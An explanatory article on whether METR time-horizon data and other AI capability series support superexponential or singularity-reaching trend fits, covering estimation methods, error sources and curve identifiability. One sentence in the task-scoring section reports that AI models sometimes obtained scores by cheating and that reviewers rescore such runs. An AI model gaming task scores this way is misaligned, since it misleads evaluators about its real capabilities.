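# Superexponential trend fits to AI capability data and whether the data can support them

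## What is measured, and what growing faster than exponentially means

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals, and superexponentially when each doubling takes less time than the last. People who chart AI progress disagree about whether it is exponential or superexponential. The difference matters for forecasting because some superexponential curves reach infinity at a specific date, and such a curve fitted to AI data can do so within a few years.

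Most of the argument concerns one chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives AI models software tasks that human professionals have been timed on, and plots the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with about a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and fitted a straight line to 12 leading models on a logarithmic plot, which means that task length doubles at a steady rate. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

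Other readers expect the line to bend upward. In a later note for METR, one of the chart's main authors accepts that there is a good argument for this: a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so the measure must at some point outgrow any exponential. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, includes such a bend in its forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to 15 of METR's models. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, so on this reading the steepest growth was already over.

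That S-curve has since failed. The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height at the midpoint, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of the best models of November 2026 at about a working week. An S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint is still possible, and Ge and colleagues hold that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

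### Four kinds of series

Each point on METR's chart is one AI model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. In the original paper, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

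The height of each point is a statistical estimate based on a model's successes and failures across all the tasks, so unlike the release date, it has a margin of error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks but only 26 models on METR's chart as of May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November 2026. The new tasks are much longer, and the human times for them are mostly estimates, according to Faisal.

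The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Each data point is again one model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, quotes scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for o3. The size of a scoring point isn't tied to anything outside the index, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a drawback of combining so many tests. Two hours is twice one hour, but nobody can say what multiple of ability separates 149 from 127, so people who work with ECI speak of points gained per year. Trend lines are often fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that held the top score when they came out, so they use far fewer data points than there are models scored. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI.

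Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Analysts count the arithmetic operations in a training run and multiply by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations for the same result, each operation counts as ten. Each data point is one training run or, in some studies, one year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute, before any correction for efficiency, doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Efficiency is harder to observe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated it by training small models on one published recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12.0 times and better models improved it 3.7 times. One recipe a year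 makes a very short series, and the training runs were far below commercial scale.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, the raw product of the first stage of training, predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and researchers also report it as log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's loss curve, that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's series gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

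The series do not have to move together, so a claim that AI progress has accelerated needs to name the series it is based on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period of almost three years, METR's horizons went from minutes to hours. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, by Lorica's account, and much of the 22-point gap between their ECI scores came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while ECI and another METR index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR has so far offered only a hypothesis to explain this mismatch.

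### Logarithmic plots and doubling times

On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary plot. The step from one minute to two minutes is therefore as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. Anything that doubles at a fixed interval rises by the same distance each time, so it forms a straight line.

The slope of that line is the growth rate. A quantity with a doubling time of *d* months multiplies by 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.5 months means more than 10 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's revised estimates, uses this comparison to convey the size of the revision. Curvature is the rate at which the growth rate changes. A straight line on a logarithmic plot has no curvature, and where the line bends upward, the doubling time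 is shrinking.

The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 and first double after four months. One keeps doubling every four months, while each doubling of the other takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings so far | Size | Steady growth: months elapsed | Shrinking doublings: length of the latest, in months | Shrinking doublings: months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
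| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.60 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 3.24 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 2.62 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 | 1.55 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 80 | 0.54 | 35.1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 120 | 0.19 | 38.3 |

The last column stays below 40 because the doubling times 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … add up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the curve becomes infinite at month 40, its singularity date. The date is a property of the curve, and nobody expects to observe an infinite quantity then. The steady quantity has reached 1,024 by month 40.

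Doubling times can keep shrinking without the curve ever reaching a singularity. Suppose successive doublings took 4, 2, 1.33, 1 and 0.8 months, with the *n*th taking 4/*n*. Growth would at first be much faster than anything in the table, but the sum 4 + 2 + 1.33 + … has no upper limit, so the curve stays finite on every date. Whether a curve reaches a singularity therefore depends on doublings far beyond those observed.

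### Fast growth, one speed-up, and continuous acceleration

People arguing about AI progress often conflate three claims: that growth is fast, that it sped up at some point, and that it keeps speeding up.

The evidence for fast growth is strong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. (The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.) But a doubling time of a few months is compatible with exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic plot and has no singularity, however short the doubling time.

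A single speed-up looks like two straight lines joined at a trend break, with the later one steeper. After the break, the doubling time is constant again. nostalgebraist (2024) reads the frontier of ECI this way in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened that year and still in use. In this reading, the slope was about constant before and after mid-to-late 2024, when it roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. When nostalgebraist separates the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic each show the pace doubling once, Anthropic's about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although a single straight line fitted best on one of its four measures, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2.

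A speed-up can also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers were rapidly raising the scale of reinforcement learning towards that of pretraining, which they could do only once. If the acceleration stopped there, it would bring the older trend forward by less than a year in total.

Continuous acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising and never settles at a new constant value. Only this kind of growth is superexponential in the sense that can lead to a singularity. Successively shorter doubling times look like evidence for it, and METR's data show them. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November 2026 update.

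Yet a single break can produce much the same run. Suppose the doubling time dropped once, from 210 days to 110, in the middle of a year. That year would contain 0.87 doublings at the old pace and 1.66 at the new one. The average would be one doubling every 144 days, although the doubling time was never 144 days at any point in the year.

Comparisons between two periods have a similar weakness. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Either a one-time increase in the growth rate or continuous acceleration could produce that ratio. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. That is a reason to expect more acceleration, but it depends on a view of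 the cause that the ratio alone can't confirm.

### When data identify a curve

Data identify a curve when they can distinguish it from the alternatives. Suppose someone heats a kettle of water and records temperatures of 20, 35, 50 and 65 degrees at half-minute intervals. Those readings identify the rate of heating quite well, even if the thermometer is slightly faulty, but they don't show what happens at 100. Anyone who predicts that the temperature will level off there is relying on experience of boiling water. Without that experience, a person could extend the line to 140 and still be consistent with every reading. METR makes the same point about S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

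An upward bend is about as hard to identify. In the table's two schedules, the accelerating quantity is only 31% ahead of the steady one after one year, but it is ahead by a factor of 6.5 after two years and about 7,400 after three. The one-year gap is smaller than the error bars on a single time horizon, which METR says have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models, though somewhat narrower for comparisons between models. A shape is weakly identifiable if only a very large or very precise sample could distinguish it from the alternatives, and METR's chart has a few dozen models at most.

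Forecasters still have to pick a curve. Getting from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) to one working year (about 2,000) takes 5.6 doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that takes a little over three years. At the new pace of 3.6 months, it takes 20 months, or 16 if each doubling after the first also takes 10% less time than the last, which would produce a singularity at month 36. The choice between the old and new pace therefore matters more for a nearby target than whether doubling times shrink, but the shrinking matters more for distant targets. According to METR's note, the setting that controls this shrinking in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. The AI Futures Project is the group behind AI 2027.

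New data points have not quickly settled whether growth is faster than exponential. A post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's horizon at 80% success as 25 minutes. A commenter compared this with the four hours that AI 2027's superexponential line showed for the end of 2025, and called it strong evidence against the curve. In January 2026 Cotra made a forecast close to the long-run exponential, with a median of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The previous leader, Opus 4.5, came out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that would have grown to 6.4 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is inside the interval.

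## How time-horizon estimates are made, and how their errors can bend the trend

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours from more than a thousand passes and failures. The steps in that calculation explain why the interval around the estimate is so wide, and how errors in the newest estimates can make a steady trend appear to accelerate or hide a real acceleration.

### From tasks to a data point

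The original chart used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks from HCAST that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which Kwa and colleagues rated at eight hours each. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, 31 of these take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed a different set-up for using tools. Most of the new estimates fell within the intervals around the old ones.

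METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) When a task has no usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian count such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks. The share was about 12% in the first suite.

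Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating, and rescore them.

The next step is a curve for each model. The chance *p* that the model completes a task of length *t* is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

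The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals the unknown *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, the slope β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β.

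An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, the multiplier is about 0.1 and the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. With β at 1, it would be three hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes (β) between about 0.8 and 1.

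METR picks the *h* and β that make the model's record most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 20 variants of one problem don't dominate. METR uses release dates only when it plots the results, so the fits to individual models don't force the points onto a line.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which draws a new task suite at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to it. The draw selects task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

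The number of tasks matters much more to this interval than the number of attempts, because a model tends to get the same result each time it tries a given task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

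### What an error does to the shape

Whether an error bends the trend depends on how the error changes from older models to newer ones. The table shows five imaginary models, released six months apart, whose true horizons double with each release.

| | Horizons, in hours | Apparent doubling times, in months |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Every horizon 50% too high | 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 24 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
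| Error grows by 10% with each model | 1, 2.2, 4.8, 10.6, 23.4 | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3, 5.3 |
| Only the last two too high, by 20% and 50% | 1, 2, 4, 9.6, 24 | 6, 6, 4.8, 4.5 |

A constant percentage error moves the trend line up or down, and a steadily growing one tilts it. Overstating only the newest models' horizons makes a plain exponential look superexponential, with shrinking doubling times. Understating them can hide superexponential growth. If the true horizons were those in the bottom row and the suite understated the last two, the chart would show the perfect exponential in the top row.

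Some of METR's errors are clearly of the harmless kind, such as those from the choice of people to time. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. Using maintainers' times would make the estimated time horizons much shorter, but the slope of the trend need not change.

Luck in the choice of tasks has a similar effect. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, and a suite with many easy ones raises every model's horizon together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any individual horizon, even though each point has wide error bars. Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks, however, affect models less evenly. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, fails nearly all tasks estimated at eight hours, whether they really take five hours or fifteen.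 A mistake in those estimates barely changes GPT-4's horizon but can change Opus 4.6's a lot.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems, shows how errors in time estimates can tilt the trend. Kwa and colleagues computed horizons from its published time estimates and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier problems in particular. That would make the horizons of weaker models too low, so progress from weaker to stronger models would look too fast.

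### Errors that grow near the ceiling

The longest task in the suite is 30 hours. With the values above, the fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of completing a task of that length, so the suite has no tasks long enough that the model almost always fails. Past the 50% point, the curve therefore depends largely on its assumed shape. The first effect is a wide and lopsided interval. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower bound of 5.3 hours, while the upper bound of 66 hours is 5.5 times the estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

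Missing long tasks can also bias the estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example, using a different suite to measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The fit to short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the horizon to about 19 minutes.

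Such problems usually affect the horizon estimate through the slope β. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours if β is 1, but ten hours if β is 0.6. A weak model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 minutes if β is 1, but only 6 minutes if β is 0.6. Anything that makes the curves too flat therefore raises the estimated horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones.

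METR made this kind of mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its code included regularization, a penalty on large values of β that slightly flattened every curve. According to METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the whole trend, but it affects the most recent part, where people look for a bend.

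The logistic curve has a similar weakness. It makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but models sometimes fail them. Scoring 90% where the curve gives 99.9% is penalized so heavily that the best fit is a flatter curve. To test the effect, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed results were better. Reasonable alternatives that METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gave all models the same slope, β. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and adopted the shared slope as their baseline.

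Noise in the human times also distorts estimates most among the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because selecting the longest recorded times also selects for upward errors. A task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated. As a result, the newest models' 50% horizons come out too high.

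To gauge the size of this bias, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. The correction to 50% horizons was negligible for models before Opus 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.6's by about a third. This estimate extrapolates beyond any data, and METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

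Public tasks may also distort the estimates, because a model might have seen them in training. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10% in either direction, but it reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic said that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar problems elsewhere. The more likely explanation is that the suite has few long tasks, so a model that happens to be good at four or five of them has its estimated horizon raised by several hours.

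The next table collects METR's results for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are rounded or follow from percentages that METR published.

| Calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Giving all models the same β | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
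| Leaving out public tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR concludes, correctly, that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval, though the estimate in the last row is barely above the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours. Two other success curves with the same pair of changes give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, slightly below the interval.

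A change in the estimate can stay inside the interval and still affect whether the trend appears to curve. A rise from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to 12 hours in the two and a half months between the releases means a doubling every two months, while a rise to 7 hours 11 minutes means a doubling every 4.8 months. One defensible decision about which tasks to count can therefore determine whether the result looks like a sharp acceleration or something close to the recent trend.

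Most of the corrections lower the newest 50% horizons and leave older ones roughly unchanged, so some of the recent steepening may not be real. The 80% horizons often rise instead, by as much as 100% for recent models under some of the alternative curves. A bend that appears at only one success rate is therefore weak evidence of a superexponential trend.

At least one possible error would hide acceleration. METR may have given its harder tasks to the more skilled of the people it timed. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the newest models' horizons would be longer, and their growth faster, than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler thinks this is the one bias that could change the doubling time, but could not test it and has asked METR for the data.

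### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the bend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 is the most direct test of how uncertain human times affect the trend. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler let the lengths vary to reflect the small number of timed attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks with only an estimated length. This widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, as expected, since an average over successes leaves out people who would have needed longer. The doubling time changed little by comparison, as the previous section reported.

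Errors in individual horizons affect estimates of recent curvature more than estimates of the long-run doubling time, mostly because recent curvature has to be estimated from a much shorter range. Horizons grew by 14.4 doublings from GPT-2 (two seconds) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours), but by only 2.7 from o3 (110 minutes) to Opus 4.6. If the Opus 4.6 horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the error would be one doubling, which is 7% of the full range and 37% of the recent one. Errors are also largest for the recent models.

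METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In a paper of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found the assumption roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same height on the chart.

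Allowing for the flat stretch gave better predictions on held-out tasks. It substantially changed the horizons of GPT-4-era models, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals, but the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Changing the middle of the series can alter its shape too. Nguyen and Fithian don't re-estimate the doubling time, and they say they are not challenging the exponential growth.

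One of their results supports the shape of METR's series, though perhaps not the label "time horizon". Their model also gives each AI an ability score. The score is not in hours, although the model uses human times to help estimate how hard each task is. They stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Stretching and shifting can change a line's height and slope but can't remove a bend, so the near-straight trend doesn't depend on METR's simple conversion from hours to difficulty. However, both series use the same tasks, runs and human times, so a problem with the task suite would affect them equally.

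Longer tasks could also have a flat stretch, since nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were nearly flat between, say, 50 and 500 hours, a model improving at a steady pace would pass through that range quickly, and its time horizon would appear to surge. If difficulty rose steeply there, the same improvement would look like a stall.

### The November 2026 update

In METR's latest update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to try to raise the ceiling on the time horizons the suite can measure. The newest models fail some of these tasks, which reduces the uncertainty in the part of the curve that was poorly constrained for Opus 4.6. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, which adds another source of error.

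Errors in estimating task length partly cancel over many tasks if they are independent, but not if the estimators share them. Suppose the estimators overstated the length of week-long tasks, so that today's best horizons, of about a working week, were 50% too high while those of a year ago were right. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons double 3.3 times in a year. About 0.6 of those doublings would be error, and the true doubling time would be 4.4 months. That is still faster than the earlier doubling time of seven months, but such an error could account for much of an apparent change between one year and the next.

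The update also includes a second index, MCI, which METR estimates with its own modelling method, and some open-ended tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

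Poor results on such tasks don't by themselves imply slower progress. In the original study, models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both. But if open-ended tasks made up a growing share of a suite's longest tasks, they would lower the newest horizon estimates in particular, and the curve could flatten without any slowdown in coding progress.

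## The candidate curves and how alike they look over a short period

The points on METR's chart would scatter around any trend even if every horizon were free of bias, and that scatter limits which curves an analyst can tell apart. The table lists six curves that cover most proposals about AI progress. In it, h is the time horizon, t is the date in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The other letters are parameters, which an analyst adjusts to make the curve fit.

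| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln h = a + gt | 2 | Constant growth rate |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | ln h = a + gt + ct²/2 | 3 | Growth rate rises by c every year; finite on every date |
| Double exponential | ln h = a + b·e^(kt) | 3 | Growth rate itself grows exponentially; finite on every date |
| Hyperbolic | h = C/(t_s − t)^q | 3 | Infinite at t_s |
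| Logistic | h = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 3 | Levels off at K |
| Two-segment line | ln h has slope g₁ until a break date, then slope g₂ | 4 | Constant growth rate after the break |

Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The parameter counts depend a little on convention. If q is fixed at 1 in advance, the hyperbola has two parameters, the same number as the exponential. Kwa and colleagues write the double exponential with four parameters, but one is redundant because it only shifts the date, and changing b has the same effect.

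The quadratic and double exponential curves accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is the quadratic curve, which has no singularity, although economics-inspired models could lead a reader to mistake the pattern for hyperbolic growth.

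### Where the hyperbola comes from

Hyperbolic growth arises when a quantity feeds its own growth more than proportionally. Call the quantity x and suppose that

dx/dt = k·x^(1 + 1/q).

Without the 1/q, this would be exponential growth at the constant rate k. With it, the growth rate is k·x^(1/q), which rises as x rises. If q is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever x doubles, and if q is 3, it goes up by 26%. To solve the equation, put everything that involves x on one side:

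x^(−1 − 1/q) dx = k dt.

Integrating both sides gives −q·x^(−1/q) = kt + constant. As x grows, the left side climbs towards zero, and the right side reaches zero on one particular date. Calling that date t_s turns the equation into x^(−1/q) = (k/q)(t_s − t), and therefore

x = C/(t_s − t)^q, with C = (q/k)^q.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* obtains the same curve for the human population, with δ in place of 1/q. As q gets larger, 1/q approaches zero and the hyperbola approaches an exponential. No realistic data set could distinguish a growth law with an exponent of 1.001, which has a singularity, from one with an exponent of exactly 1, which does not.

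Ord gives a general test for whether a law of the form dx/dt = f(x) leads to a singularity. Growing from x to x + dx takes time dx/f(x), so reaching infinity takes the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value to infinity. There is a singularity if that integral is finite. It is infinite for exponential growth and finite for hyperbolic growth, whose doubling times shorten by a fixed percentage, as in the earlier example that reached infinity at month 40. The law dx/dt = x·ln x falls in between and produces a double exponential. Its doubling times shorten roughly like the earlier schedule of 4, 2, 1.33 and 1 months, which is too slow for a singularity.

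Raising the ln x in that law to the power 1.01 would be enough to create a singularity. Ord therefore argues that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the law. He still considers growth that speeds up more than proportionally to be weak evidence of one.

### The curves over two years

Forecasters have only a few years of data to fit. Written in logarithms, the hyperbola is ln h = A − q·ln(t_s − t), where A is ln C. Differentiating once gives the growth rate, and differentiating again gives the curvature:

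g = q/(t_s − t) and c = q/(t_s − t)².

Let s be the number of years from the middle of the data. Close to the middle, every smooth curve is approximately

ln h ≈ a + gs + cs²/2.

The first two terms form a straight line. For an exponential, c is zero, so the line is the whole curve. For a double exponential, c = kg. A logistic curve has a negative curvature of −r²(h/K)(1 − h/K), which is close to zero while h is a small fraction of the ceiling K. A gentle bend can closely imitate a two-segment line, even though the line isn't smooth. Over a short period, then, testing whether growth is superexponential amounts to testing whether c is greater than zero.

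Suppose the doubling time is four months at the midpoint of a two-year record. The growth rate there is ln 2 ÷ ⅓, or 2.08 per year. If the true curve is a hyperbola that goes to infinity three years after the midpoint, then q = 2.08 × 3 = 6.2 and c = 2.08 ÷ 3 = 0.69 per year squared.

The next table compares this hyperbola with a quadratic and a double exponential that have the same g and c. It also includes the straight line and the two-segment line that come closest to the quadratic over the two years. The two-segment line changes slope at the midpoint, where its doubling time drops from 4.9 months to 3.4.

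| Curve | Start of data | Middle | End of data | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 min | 1.1 h | 9.0 h | 72 h | 575 h |
| Two-segment line | 10 min | 0.9 h | 10.8 h | 125 h | 1,450 h |
| Quadratic | 11 min | 1.0 h | 11.3 h | 256 h | 11,600 h |
| Double exponential | 10 min | 1.0 h | 11.8 h | 370 h | 45,200 h |
| Hyperbolic | 10 min | 1.0 h | 12.5 h | 947 h | infinite |

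Over the period the data cover, the highest and lowest curves never differ by more than about 40%, which is less than the usual error in a single horizon estimate. A year after the data end, the curves' predicted horizons range from under two working weeks to nearly half a working year.

The accelerating curves are even harder to tell from one another than from the straight line. They have the same g and c, so they differ only in the next term, the rate at which the curvature changes. By the end of the data, this difference puts the hyperbola just 11% above the quadratic.

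### How precisely a short series fixes the curvature

Particle physicists face the same estimation problem. A charged particle in a magnetic field follows a curved track. Detectors record its position at evenly spaced layers, and physicists calculate its momentum from the curvature. The standard formula for the error dates from 1963. *Some Formulas for Estimating Tracking Errors* (Innes, 1992) applies it to the parabola y = a + bx + cx²/2, which is the approximation above with different symbols.

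The derivation of the formula starts with n points, evenly spaced over L years, with independent scatter σ in ln h. A fitted straight line can match the average of s²/2 but not its departures from that average. The average of s² over the period is L²/12, so the departures are u = (s² − L²/12)/2. Least squares estimates c from these departures alone, and the variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the sum of u² over all the points.

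The average of s⁴ is L⁴/80. The average of u² is therefore (L⁴/80 − L⁴/144)/4, which simplifies to L⁴/720. Multiplying by n gives the sum, and so

standard error of c ≈ √720·σ/(L²√n) ≈ 26.8σ/(L²√n).

The length of the record matters far more than the number of points. Doubling L divides the standard error by four, while doubling n cuts it by only 29%, so a record half as long needs 16 times as many points for the same precision. This is because a curve stays closer to a straight line over a short period. A curve with curvature c is cL²/12 above its best straight line at the two ends and cL²/24 below it in the middle. For the two-year hyperbola, these gaps are about 26% at the ends and 11% in the middle.

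With σ = 0.5 and 12 points over two years, the standard error of the curvature is 26.8 × 0.5 ÷ (4 × 3.46), or 0.97 per year squared. A singularity only three years from the middle of the data would produce a true curvature of 0.69, which is smaller than the standard error.

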